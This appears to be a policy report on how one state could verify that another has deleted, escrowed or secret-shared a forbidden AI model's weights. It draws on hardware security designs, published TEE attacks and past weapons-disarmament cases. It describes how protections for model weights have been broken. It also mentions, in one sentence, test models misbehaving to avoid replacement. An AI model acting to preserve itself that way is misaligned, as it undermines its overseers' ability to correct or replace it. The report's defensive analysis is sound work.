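The secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues describe would be much simpler than the general-purpose chip that FlexHEG wraps. It would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant boundary, with no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. The module would receive questions and return answers. B could write to the weight store only once, and fixed pathways would keep the weights separate from the memory used for questions and answers.

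Gekker and colleagues say that even the best trusted execution environments depend on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if an attacker compromised it. The module would have far fewer components. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that no command releases the weights, though such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors. Gekker and colleagues also suggest the modules could support international verification.

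But this module can only run a model, so B would have to train the weights elsewhere and then load them, and could keep the original file. To prevent this, A would need B to train on something like flexHEG devices, or in a sealed building that B wipes once the weights are loaded into the modules.

The module's answers also leak information. B could collect them for a year, train a smaller model on them, and then hand over the modules for destruction. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem. The module could reveal less, for example by giving only the most likely next words instead of a probability for every word, or by adding noise. Nobody yet knows how to do this well enough for many uses.

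### Weights in the wiring

Taalas, a startup in Toronto, has gone further and made the weights part of the chip. Its first product, the HC1, has the weights of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model wired in. Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip produces 17,000 tokens a second for one user, and that Taalas can turn a model it has not worked with before into a chip in two months. AMD announced an agreement to buy the company in August 2026.

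A server full of these chips needs no file of weights, so B can't copy a drive and load the model onto an ordinary chip. The chips are also easy to count. At eight billion weights per HC1, a trillion-weight model would take 125 of them. Taalas's next design stores weights more densely, and the company planned to put a leading model on it this winter.

However, the weights are an ordinary file until the chip exists. The developer sends that file to Taalas, which turns it into a chip layout. A factory then uses the layout to make masks, the stencils for printing the wiring. The layout and the masks also contain the model, and the wiring isn't encrypted. A laboratory that can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph it could in principle read the weights, even if the chip stopped working years ago.

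This makes deletion messier than with the other designs, where erasing a key is enough. Inspectors would have to see every chip and mask ground up, and would still have to worry about the original file. Wiring is probably the strongest protection against copying by software, but Taalas developed it for speed and cost, and it offers little against a state with a good laboratory. (The HC1 stores its weights at three or six bits each, which lowers the model's quality a little, so a copy recovered from it would be slightly worse than the original.)

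### Published breaks

Of these designs, only trusted execution environments have had years of attacks from outside researchers, and the record is poor.

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published the *TEE.fail* attack. SecurityWeek reports that they extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments by placing a device between a server's processor and memory, which requires physical access. Some of these were attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted, according to The Hacker News (2025). An attacker with such a key can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, and the researchers showed that this also defeats Nvidia's protection for AI chips.

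This would seriously harm A, because the key server would check B's fake machine, accept it as genuine and send it the key to the weights. B wouldn't have to open the AI chip.

Another attack of this kind, DDRop, got past Intel's and AMD's protections in September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The attacker needed control of the server and, as before, a device attached to its memory.

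Attestation can also fail without a stolen key. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a customer could check a genuine server and then unknowingly send its data to a compromised machine. The check covers which software is running but not where the server is. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. A could therefore approve a chip in the inspected hall, and the key could still end up in a different building.

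Many devices have no such protection. *Tessera* (2026) reports recovering every weight of three small models from the memory of an Nvidia Jetson, a computer for robots and vehicles, using only software access to the device and without exploiting any flaw. It proposes decrypting weights only inside the chip, a few at a time, just before use. That would remove the readable copy from main memory, at least on small devices like the Jetson.

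The physical attacks are a bigger threat here than they are to a cloud customer, because B owns the data centre and employs its guards. Someone attacking a cloud customer would have to get into a guarded data centre and open a server.

### One opened device is enough

B can also afford equipment and staff that university researchers can't. Gekker and colleagues say that trusted execution environments were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

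A cheaper safeguard is a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows marks if someone has opened it. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider this sufficient for verifying what chips have been used for, because nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. Such enclosures suit a limit on training well, since B would have to open thousands of them to evade the limit.

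Tamper evidence suits weights badly because B might need to open only one device, once, and could then copy the weights as often as it liked. If inspectors examine 500 of 10,000 devices, they have a 5% chance of picking that one. Even if they examined all 10,000, they would learn from the marks only that a copy may already exist. Oesch and colleagues note that revocation can cut off future updates and keys but can't recall weights that someone has extracted.

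So A needs enclosures that destroy their secrets before an intruder can reach them. Petrie and Aarne also require such enclosures for promises about future use, because marks that reveal tampering will not deter an owner who no longer minds getting caught.

Still, B's staff can carry out the physical attacks only if they can work on a server unobserved. At a sealed site, A already needs guards and cameras to stop anyone from removing a drive, and they could watch the racks as well. Binding the weights to the hardware would then give A a second barrier if the guards and cameras failed. It would give A much less protection in a building that only B's people enter.

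### Whose chip is it?

Even a chip that nobody can break into may have been made by a company from a rival country. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, and Jain and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 92%.

Suppose B is the United States and A is China. China's evidence that the weights are sealed would be a signature from an American company's chip. The US government might order the company to sign something false or to hand over the keys it had put into the chips. Gekker and colleagues note that the hardware maker manages the keys by default in today's systems, and think secure weight modules may need a different arrangement.

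If B is China instead, A has less reason to doubt the signature, but B has good reason to distrust the chip. B would be putting its most valuable file on a chip designed by its rival's industry, and that chip might contain a hidden way to leak the weights or be switched off. Using Chinese-made chips would reassure B but give A the same kind of worry.

FlexHEG's designers want no one to have to trust the manufacturer. They would publish the security processor's whole design so that both sides could search it for backdoors, though the AI chip next to it could stay proprietary. Owners could compile each update from public code. The device would send nothing out without its owner's permission and should be able to work without an outside connection.

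Publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and colleagues therefore want all sides to monitor production and inspect devices at random, though they don't work out the details. A thorough inspection may require taking a chip apart, so inspectors can check only a sample, which again makes it hard for A to detect a small number of doctored devices. If B has doctored eight devices out of 10,000 and inspectors dismantle 500 at random, they have about a two-thirds chance of missing all eight.

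A could improve its odds by choosing at random which devices receive the model. If the model goes onto only 80 of the 10,000, there is a 94% chance that none of the eight doctored devices receives it. This works only if B can't swap devices afterwards, so A would still have to watch them.

### How soon could any of this be ready?

Trusted execution environments are commercially available. Jain and colleagues report that these environments increase response times by roughly 10% to 20%, and that most AI services run without them.

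FlexHEG is further off. In 2024 its designers were building a demonstration from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but didn't intend it to meet all their security requirements. They were confident that some version would work, but unsure how secure it could be.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that chipmakers would need one to four years to build the hardware into all leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Even if chipmakers had started that month, the change would finish between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

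Adding the hardware to existing chips would be quicker, for example by replacing the component that connects a chip to the network. This approach might also suit countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest chips. But B might find it easier to separate the added part from the chip, so the enclosure would have to prevent separation. New firmware would be quicker still, but it would rely on whatever physical security the chips already have.

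The secure weight module still needs basic work. The usual US standard for tamper resistance, FIPS 140-3, wasn't written with state attackers in mind. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that protection capable of stopping such attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete module to be several years from production.

Old chips will matter to A for longer than these dates suggest, because Petrie and Aarne count a chip as displaced once it is no longer useful for frontier development, and B could still run a stolen copy on it. None of these designs helps with B's secret run, which took place on ordinary chips.

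## Who could hold the weights if they are not destroyed?

Wiping drives, destroying keys and crushing chips are all meant to leave nobody with the model. B could instead hand the model to someone else, or keep it in a form that B can't use alone. Either option is riskier for A than deletion, because someone could still steal the model, so there has to be a good reason to keep it.

### Why keep a forbidden model?

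One reason to keep the weights is that they may be needed as evidence. B may dispute that it broke the agreement, and investigators can't test the model or replay its training once the files are gone. Even after a ruling, inspectors could compare any suspicious file with the original.

Safety researchers would also want the model. Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, a technical body could test models that states had trained lawfully, to check whether the training limits were still set at the right level. The body would learn much more about what the limits prevent by testing a model trained well above them.

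B may hope to use the model lawfully one day. The draft agreement is meant to last only until advanced AI is safe to build, though that could take decades. B has spent months and a lot of money on the training run, and would probably give up the model more readily if there were a chance of getting it back.

Some developers have also promised to keep their old models. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its stated reasons were that some users are attached to particular models, that researchers can still learn from old ones, that models in tests had sometimes misbehaved to avoid replacement, and that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. A treaty requiring deletion could conflict with this promise,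 though Anthropic has since made an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement.

How hard custody is depends on why the weights are kept. Weights kept as evidence can stay in a vault for years, but researchers have to run the model and examine its weights. B hopes to use the weights later, so it needs a custodian who can return them.

### What the draft treaty requires

The draft from Scher and colleagues has fifteen articles, and none of them obliges a state to delete or surrender a finished model.

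The nearest provisions concern training. With approval, a state may carry out runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, but it must give the technical body checkpoints, including the final model, on request. Inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of the building. A state that discovers a run above the limit must report it and halt it if it is still going, but B's run has already finished.

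The penalties mostly concern hardware. If the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which could include military strikes. Protective actions end once the state has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chip clusters or "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). A state that leaves the agreement has to hand over or disable both. One could argue that the weights of a powerful model are an ASI-enabling asset, but the draft's only example is chipmaking equipment.

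Scher and colleagues left this gap because they want to stop training before a dangerous model exists. They write that if one already existed, governments would also have to control its use, which would take more invasive measures. They also accept that older models will stay in use. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the proposed limit, many of them published, and the draft restricts only further training of these models.

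Two other clauses would cause problems if the technical body became a custodian. The body must pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Taken literally, this might include a checkpoint, although another article denies states access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. The Council acts by consensus, so if B were one of its two members, B could probably block a finding that B had broken the agreement.

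### Few proposals mention escrow

Very few proposals would put finished weights in escrow. The clearest discussion of escrow between states is in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), but it concerns money and chips. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option, which they call speculative, is for the United States to place valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it breaks its word.

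*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes up Petrie and colleagues' idea of model locking, in which chips encrypt the weights during training and the model runs outside approved environments only if an oversight body grants a key. The developer keeps the encrypted weights, and the oversight body holds the key in escrow.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses a wider set of arrangements, called "shared model governance", in which nobody can train or run a model unless all the parties agree. These arrangements are for models whose developers accepted the rules beforehand. Nobody seems to have worked out how to handle escrow for a model that a state trained in secret and then offered to give up.

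### A deposit takes nothing away

If B gives a custodian a drive with the weights on it, B can still run the model from the copy on its own servers. Uranium is different because a country no longer has the material it ships away. In December 2015 Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia under its nuclear deal with six world powers. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran had to enrich more uranium to rebuild its stock, which passed the deal's limit of 300 kilograms in July 2019.

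The smallpox virus is a closer match to model weights, because a laboratory can grow more of it from a single vial. Since the mid-1980s only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have kept the virus with World Health Organization (WHO) permission. The WHO inspects both, but it had to rely on other countries' assurances that they had kept none. In 2014 staff at the US National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found forgotten vials from the 1950s in a storage room, and tests found live virus in two of them.

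Custody of weights therefore works only together with deletion. B has to hand over one copy and then convince A that it has no others, which is as hard as it was before. If B does have a hidden copy, the deposit has only created one more place from which the model could leak. (B also has to show that the deposit is the real model and not a stand-in.)

This makes weights a poor guarantee of good behaviour. The escrow in Patell and Guest's paper works because losing the deposit would harm the depositor, but B loses nothing when a custodian destroys a file that B still has. B would do better to add something it can't copy. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them. B could offer chips on similar terms and forfeit them if a hidden copy were found. B would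 then have more to lose from being caught with a hidden copy, though the arrangement wouldn't show that none existed.

The rest of this section mostly assumes that B has no other copy, perhaps because split keys and sealed hardware protected the model from the start of training.

### Two locks in B's own country

B may prefer to keep the drives in a vault on its own territory. A's inspectors would hold the key to one of the door's two locks, and cameras and seals would record any entry. This arrangement fits the draft treaty's ban on removing storage devices and resembles ordinary nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras in place worldwide, according to agency figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

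Seals and cameras reveal a break-in but don't prevent it. A warning is useful when low-enriched uranium is stolen, because turning it into a bomb takes time. But B's soldiers could cut through the vault door, copy a terabyte of weights in about four minutes at 4,000 megabytes a second, and have the model running that evening.

A's inspectors are a risk to B as well, since one of them might copy the drives during a visit.

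Splitting the key between A and B solves much of this, because neither raiders at the vault nor a dishonest inspector would get a readable file. A could also erase its half as soon as the alarm sounded. Someone would need help from insiders on both sides to leak the model, and the two governments would have to agree before either could use it.

If the agreement collapses, B has the drives and A has half of a key, which A will presumably erase. This outcome suits A well, but B worries that A might erase its half during an unrelated dispute and permanently destroy the model. B could ask a neutral state to hold a copy of A's half, but A would then have to trust that state never to give it to B.

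### Deposit in a third state

If A and B instead choose a third state, C, to hold the weights, B can no longer easily send soldiers to seize them, but C now has the model. If the weights are readable, C can run them on a single server without anyone noticing, and a forbidden model has spread to another country.

Russia had little to gain from Iran's uranium, because it already had a huge stock. The equivalent custodian for B's model would be a state that already had a better model. Few states have one, and they are likely to be A, B or a close ally of one of them. So C should receive only an encrypted file, with A and B again each holding half of the key. C could then lose the file or refuse to return it, but it couldn't use or leak the model.

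At that point the location of the machine that decrypts the file matters far more than the location of the file itself. Putting the machine in a third state, C, does have an advantage over a vault in B's country, because hardware protections are weakest against an owner who can open the server unobserved, and B wouldn't own the servers in C's data centre. Researchers from both sides could send questions to the model there while guards from A and B watched the racks. But C would own the servers, so A and B would have to worry about C's engineers instead.

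Patell and Guest discuss when a custodian should return a deposit, a problem that also applies to weights. If the date is fixed, the depositor can behave well until then and break its promise the next day. They suggest setting the date well after AI has reached some agreed level, or never returning the asset but letting the depositor use it remotely. Remote use of a model is risky because the depositor could train a new model on the answers.

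They also point out that a state with powerful AI might take its deposit back by force. As a partial remedy, they suggest that the custodian destroy the deposit as soon as it sees an attack, so that the attacker has to strike two targets at once. Weights are easier to destroy than chips or gold, since the custodian only has to destroy a key. But a false alarm could also destroy the only copy, along with the evidence.

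If the agreement collapses, C still holds a file that matters to two hostile powers, and both will put pressure on C. C can truthfully say that the file is useless without both halves of the key. But if C has been running the model, its machines may hold the whole key, and A would want them switched off first.

### An international agency

An agency could hold the weights in its own building, with staff from many countries who watch each other. This design suits safety research better than the others so far. Under the draft treaty, the technical body would already collect checkpoints and test models, at its own facilities or at monitored data centres.

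The agency would also become a prime target for theft, because it might hold several states' forbidden models in one building. The intelligence services of A and B would try to place people on the staff, and researchers who examine readable weights could carry them out on a memory card. The host country could surround the building with troops.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes President Eisenhower's proposal for an international "nuclear bank" that would hold fissile material. In practice, the IAEA has mostly inspected material that states keep themselves. The paper proposes that allied states train a model together, with the option of sending the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country. That is sensible for a model that all the members may use, but doing the same with a forbidden model would create more sites to guard.

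The WHO doesn't store smallpox itself either. It approves research and inspects the two laboratories that do, which belong to rival powers. Under the same arrangement, A and B would each hold one copy of the model. Neither would have an advantage or need to trust a third party, but A would gain a forbidden model, and other countries might well object.

Smallpox also shows how long temporary custody can last. The WHO's member states first planned to destroy the remaining virus in the 1990s but have repeatedly postponed it, partly because researchers still wanted the virus for work on vaccines and drugs. The destruction of an interesting model would probably be postponed in the same way, so A should expect custody "until the research is finished" to last decades.

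An agency has no army, so if the agreement collapses, whoever reaches its files first will get them. The draft treaty requires a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving, but has no rule for the checkpoints that the technical body already holds. A and B could agree at the start that the agency will erase everything on notice of withdrawal unless both of them object. The agency's director would then have to carry out the erasure while one of the two most powerful countries demanded the opposite.

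### Splitting the model by layers

In each of these designs, someone has to decrypt the model before anyone can run it. A and B could avoid this by each holding part of the weights and running the model together.

Dividing the model by layers would barely slow it down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version in which an internationally monitored data centre computes one crucial layer and ordinary data centres compute the rest. B couldn't use the model without the monitored site.

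But B could try to train a replacement for the missing layer. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) measured how much training this takes for someone who has the rest of the model and all the training data. The experiments used image classifiers and agents that play video games. The agents were harder to complete, and the difficulty generally depended more on the type and position of the missing layers than on how many weights they contained. The paper concluded that splitting might be good enough for some models that are very expensive to train.

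B would be an especially strong attacker because it has the original data and could record the inputs and outputs of A's layer each time it ran the model with A. Those records are ideal for training a replacement for that layer.

### Splitting every weight

Secret sharing avoids this weakness by splitting each weight the way A and B could split a key. The toy model's weights are 12, 53, 88 and 7. A's shares are four random numbers: 47, 81, 30 and 66. B's shares are the numbers that, when added to A's, give sums whose last two digits are the weights: 65, 72, 58 and 41. For the first weight, 47 + 65 = 112, which gives 12. B can't use its list alone as a starting point for further training.

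A and B can calculate with the shares without putting them together. To add the first two weights, A adds its shares and gets 28, and B adds its own and gets 37. Together these make 65, which is 12 + 53. *CrypTen* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) describes software from Facebook that runs neural networks this way.

Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder, and the model has to do it constantly. The values passing between layers must stay hidden too, because someone who saw enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could work out its weights. To multiply hidden numbers *x* and *y*:

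1. A helper picks random numbers *a* and *b*, works out *c* = *ab*, and gives A and B shares of all three.
2. A and B reveal *x* − *a* and *y* − *b* to each other. These look random, because *a* and *b* are.
3. Each side uses its shares to calculate its part of the answer from

*xy* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + *a*(*y* − *b*) + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*)

Say *x* is the weight 12 and *y* is 5. If the helper picks *a* = 70 and *b* = 21, then *c* is 1,470, or 70 after keeping only the last two digits. A and B reveal 42 and 84. The formula gives 70 + 882 + 5,880 + 3,528 = 10,360. Its last two digits are 60, which is 12 × 5.

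The helper is a weak point. If a neutral state is the helper and secretly tells B that *a* was 70, B adds the revealed 42, gets 112, and knows that the weight is 12. Together they could recover the whole model this way. Knott and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that could replace the helper, but they used a helper because it is faster.

The security proof holds even if all but one of the parties pool what they know, but it assumes that everyone follows the protocol, and a state might not. Some protocols tolerate cheating, but they are slower.

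### What it costs to run a model on shares

Even the fast protocols are extremely slow. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that small networks took roughly 50 to 200 times as long in CrypTen as normal, not counting delays from sending data between parties. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the first system to run a model with seven billion weights needed about five minutes per token, and most researchers still test only much smaller models. By comparison, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% from trusted execution environments.

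At five minutes a token, a 700-token answer takes about two and a half days. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would take about twelve hours per token.

Newer systems are faster. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports that two servers, each with a modern graphics chip, processed 128 tokens with the language model BERT-large in 3.0 seconds. But BERT-large has only about 340 million weights, and the run used 2.4 gigabytes of traffic and 37 gigabytes of random data prepared in advance.

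A might not mind the slowness, since B couldn't do much harm with a model that takes days to answer. But safety researchers may need many thousands of answers, so a model that slow would be useless to them. If nobody needs to run the model, encrypting the weights and splitting the 32-byte key protects them just as well and is far simpler. Secret-sharing the weights themselves makes sense only if A and B want to run the model occasionally and don't trust any hardware to hold it.

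### Pieces that stop fitting together

In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research propose a much faster method for models divided by layers. They want strangers on the internet to train and run a large model together without any of them getting a full copy. Each participant holds a few consecutive layers, but a thief could join, copy those layers, leave, and rejoin under other names until they had the whole set.

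Their defence is to keep changing the pieces so that copies from different times don't match. For example, if one participant's layer multiplies its input by 12 and the next participant's layer multiplies the result by 53, the model multiplies by 636 overall. The participants can double the first number and halve the second, giving 24 and 26.5, without changing the product. Later they multiply the first by five and divide the second by five, giving 120 and 5.3. A thief who copied the 24 before this second change and the 5.3 after it would get 127.2 instead of 636. The real method uses large random matrices instead of single numbers, and the participants are supposed to discard each matrix after using it.

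In tests on two models with about half a billion and one billion weights, 10,000 such changes left the models' predictions almost the same. A change every 30 seconds slowed the larger model by about 3%. When Long and colleagues combined layers taken from that model at different times, the resulting model initially performed about as badly as one with random weights. Repairing it took at least 60% of the computing needed to train an equally good model from scratch.

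That would put off a hobbyist, but B has already paid for the whole run and might pay 60% of that price to get the model back. The method also assumes that most participants are honest and that no attacker controls more than a small part of the computing. If A and B were the only participants, B would take part in every change at the border between its layers and A's, and nothing could force it to discard the matrices. If B kept them, it could match any stolen copy of A's layers to its own, regardless of when it stole the copy. The method would therefore need many holders, most of them independent of B.

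Long and colleagues have so far simulated it only on single machines. They also warn that nobody can inspect such a model's weights or disable the model, which rules out some safety evaluations. That defeats one of the main reasons for keeping B's model.

If the agreement collapses after a model has been divided by layers, B still has most of a working model and a strong reason to retrain the rest. If the weights were secret-shared instead, each side has only a terabyte or more of random numbers, and either can make the loss of the model permanent by erasing its share.

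## What has counted as proof of destruction before?

Governments have had to judge claims of destruction before, mostly about things that are harder to copy than a file. In three well-documented cases, a state said it had got rid of forbidden weapons, and international inspectors had to check whether that was true. They came to believe South Africa. They didn't believe Syria, whose account was false, or Iraq, although its final account was mostly right.

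### Iraq destroyed its weapons in secret

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The resolution said this had to happen "under international supervision" (quoted in a later inspectors' report, United Nations, 1999).

Where Iraq complied, the evidence of destruction was good. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) reports that inspectors watched Iraq destroy 22,000 filled chemical munitions, 690 tons of chemical agents and over 3,000 tons of ingredients between 1991 and 1994. UNMOVIC succeeded UNSCOM as the UN body inspecting Iraq for these weapons.

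But in March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had kept some forbidden weapons, and said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies puts the hidden share at two thirds of Iraq's operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons (including empty ones) and all of its biological weapons. Iraq denied until 1995 that it had made any biological weapons.

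Iraq's purchases exposed its biological weapons program. Foreign suppliers told inspectors how much growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria, they had sold to Iraq, and Iraq couldn't account for it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted to producing biological agents in bulk. After a senior general, Hussein Kamel, defected the next month, it also admitted that it had put the agents into 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs. Iraq said it had destroyed all these weapons in the summer of 1991, but it had no complete records of the destruction.

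Inspectors therefore had to work out what Iraq had destroyed four years earlier. Iraq showed them where it had blown up the bombs and dumped the agents. As UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003) explains, soil from one dump contained raised levels of anthrax spores, which supported Iraq's account, but inspectors couldn't tell from it how much Iraq had destroyed. In early 2003 Iraq dug up more bomb parts, which brought the number of bombs accounted for to 128 out of 157. It was still looking for the other 29 when the inspectors left in March.

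Inspectors also never verified what had happened to about 1.6 tons of Iraq's VX, a nerve agent, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives. Iraq first said that it had only studied VX in the laboratory. In 1996 it said that it had made 3.9 tons and destroyed all of it in 1991, along with the records.

By March 2003 the open questions filled a 173-page document, UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003). The United States and its allies invaded that month, partly over weapons that Iraq no longer had. Their searches found no stockpiles, and in 2006 UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq had apparently destroyed all its bulk biological agents in 1991, as it had claimed since 1995. Few people believed that claim until foreign armies had searched the country.

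If B deleted its model before A's inspectors arrived, even as a gesture of good faith, it would repeat Iraq's mistake, because A could no longer check what B had deleted.

Supervision also has limits when inspectors don't know what is being destroyed. In October 1991 UN chemical weapons inspectors watched Iraq destroy dozens of empty bombs, and didn't realise that Iraq had built them for biological weapons. The bombs had black stripes and an unusual inner coating, but the inspectors didn't yet know what those meant. A's inspectors could likewise watch B wipe a drive without knowing which model was on it.

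### South Africa's uranium added up

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, then took them apart before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Like Iraq, it did this without inspectors and at first kept the programme secret. The inventory of nuclear material it gave the IAEA in 1991 didn't mention weapons, according to the Belfer Center. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed them only in March 1993.

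The IAEA nevertheless came to accept South Africa's account. In *Nuclear Verification in South Africa*, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), who worked for the agency, describe how inspectors compared the plants' operating and accounting records with the remaining uranium. After de Klerk's announcement, the agency added nuclear weapons experts to the team. The inspectors needed a lot of help from South Africa to enter closed plants and read old operating records.

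This method works because an enrichment plant can't create uranium-235, the kind of uranium these bombs need. The plant can only separate it from other uranium. If records show that 500 kilograms of uranium-235 entered a plant and inspectors find 300 kilograms in the waste, the product should contain 200 kilograms. If the state can show inspectors only 140, then 60 kilograms are missing, which is enough for a bomb. Measurements have errors, so the numbers never match exactly and a small amount can always stay unexplained. Later in 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of a missing stock or of a surviving weapons programme.

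The difference from Iraq had more to do with the records and help that South Africa gave than with the inspectors. Demetrius Perricos led the IAEA's team in South Africa and was later acting head of UNMOVIC, according to VCDNP's *Understanding South Africa's Past Nuclear Weapons Programme*. The material mattered too. According to a talk published by the Washington Institute, nuclear weapons are the simplest kind to find because they leave distinctive traces.

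The IAEA couldn't settle the part of the case most relevant to B. South Africa said it had also destroyed its weapon drawings and computer software, according to a note from the time of the inspections, *South Africa* (2023) in an online archive. No inspector could prove that nobody had kept a copy. This mattered less than it might have, because a bomb design is useless without the uranium, which the IAEA had counted.

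South Africa also had chemical and biological weapons programmes, but only the nuclear one went through international verification, as *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* points out. In 1997, police investigating Wouter Basson, who had run the chemical and biological programmes, found trunks of programme documents at an associate's house.

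### Syria destroyed what it had declared

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It declared 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website about Arab politics. Ships took the declared chemicals out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, verified the destruction of all 27 declared production plants, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

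Syria's chemical disarmament looked far better than Iraq's secret demolitions, because Syria had made a declaration and inspectors had checked the destruction. But the inspectors could certify only what Syria had declared. President Bashar al-Assad's government amended its declaration 20 times without satisfying the OPCW, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). The OPCW has resolved seven of the 26 problems it has raised since 2014. In 2017, three years after the declared chemicals had left the country, Syria attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin.

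After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors visit sites and question former weapons experts. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* reports that it has also handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents (Flatoff, 2026). The OPCW now has information about more than 100 undeclared locations that may have been involved in the programme. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the find confirmed that Assad's government had withheld information, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

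Evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates. In August 2025, former experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo. Inspectors had to wait for safe conditions, and when they arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. According to the OPCW's February report, the Syrian authorities said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard. At the scrapyard, inspectors saw pieces that may have come from gas cylinders.

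States disagreed about whether the evidence was good enough. Russia told the Security Council in September 2026 that OPCW officials had dragged the matter out for more than ten years for political reasons, according to an automatic transcript in United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). But in 2021 most OPCW members had distrusted Syria enough to suspend some of its rights under the convention until it declared everything and resolved all the open questions.

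In November 2025 the members relaxed this condition, letting the OPCW's Executive Council decide based on progress whether to restore Syria's rights. The Council restored them in July 2026. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the newly found bombs. But Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he doesn't expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate.

The states on the Council therefore accepted an incomplete account from a government that let inspectors in and had no reason to protect Assad's secrets. A may instead have to judge B's claim while the people who ordered the forbidden run are still in charge.

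### What would a deleted file leave behind?

B would have much less physical evidence to show than Iraq did. A blown-up bomb leaves metal that inspectors can count and test for traces of anthrax. A properly wiped drive holds no trace of the model, and a shredded one leaves fragments that could have come from any drive.

Destroying the encryption key leaves the encrypted file intact, and A can compare its hash with one that B committed to earlier. If A had already checked which model the file contained, a match would be rather like finding the casing of a numbered bomb. A still wouldn't know whether B had kept an unencrypted copy.

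A can also rely less on decay than UNMOVIC could. UNMOVIC judged that any biological agent in Iraq's missing bombs would no longer work after twelve years in the ground, but a copy of the weights would still work perfectly after that long if B kept it on a sound drive.

Records would probably be B's best evidence. UNMOVIC calls a country's own documents critical, because the physical evidence may no longer exist, and warns that destroying them can create doubts that are never resolved. B should therefore keep its training logs, hashes, purchase orders and staff lists when it deletes the model. Records that others hold, such as a chipmaker's delivery records or foreign satellite images of B's data centre, are harder for B to fake, just as Iraq couldn't edit its suppliers' sales figures.

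These records could help A work out how many large models B had trained, since training uses a lot of chips and power. They wouldn't show how many copies B had made, or even set an upper limit on that number, as South Africa's records did for the uranium it could be hiding.

The closest match to B's weights in these cases is an opened vial of Iraq's seed stock, the small samples of bacteria from which it grew its biological agents. UNMOVIC notes that a state can grow large amounts from a single vial. Iraq had imported 103 vials, handed over 90 of them unopened and said that it had used the other 13. UNMOVIC considered it virtually impossible to account for everything grown from opened vials, because Iraq could have spread samples around the country. Inspectors could also never confirm Iraq's claim that it had sterilised its working stock by the end of 1990.

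In its March 2003 working document, UNMOVIC suggested that stronger monitoring could provide "compensation and confidence" where it couldn't resolve old questions. For seed stock, this meant watching for laboratories that might grow new agents. A could similarly watch B's computing, but a hidden copy of the model can run on so few chips that A would have trouble noticing it.

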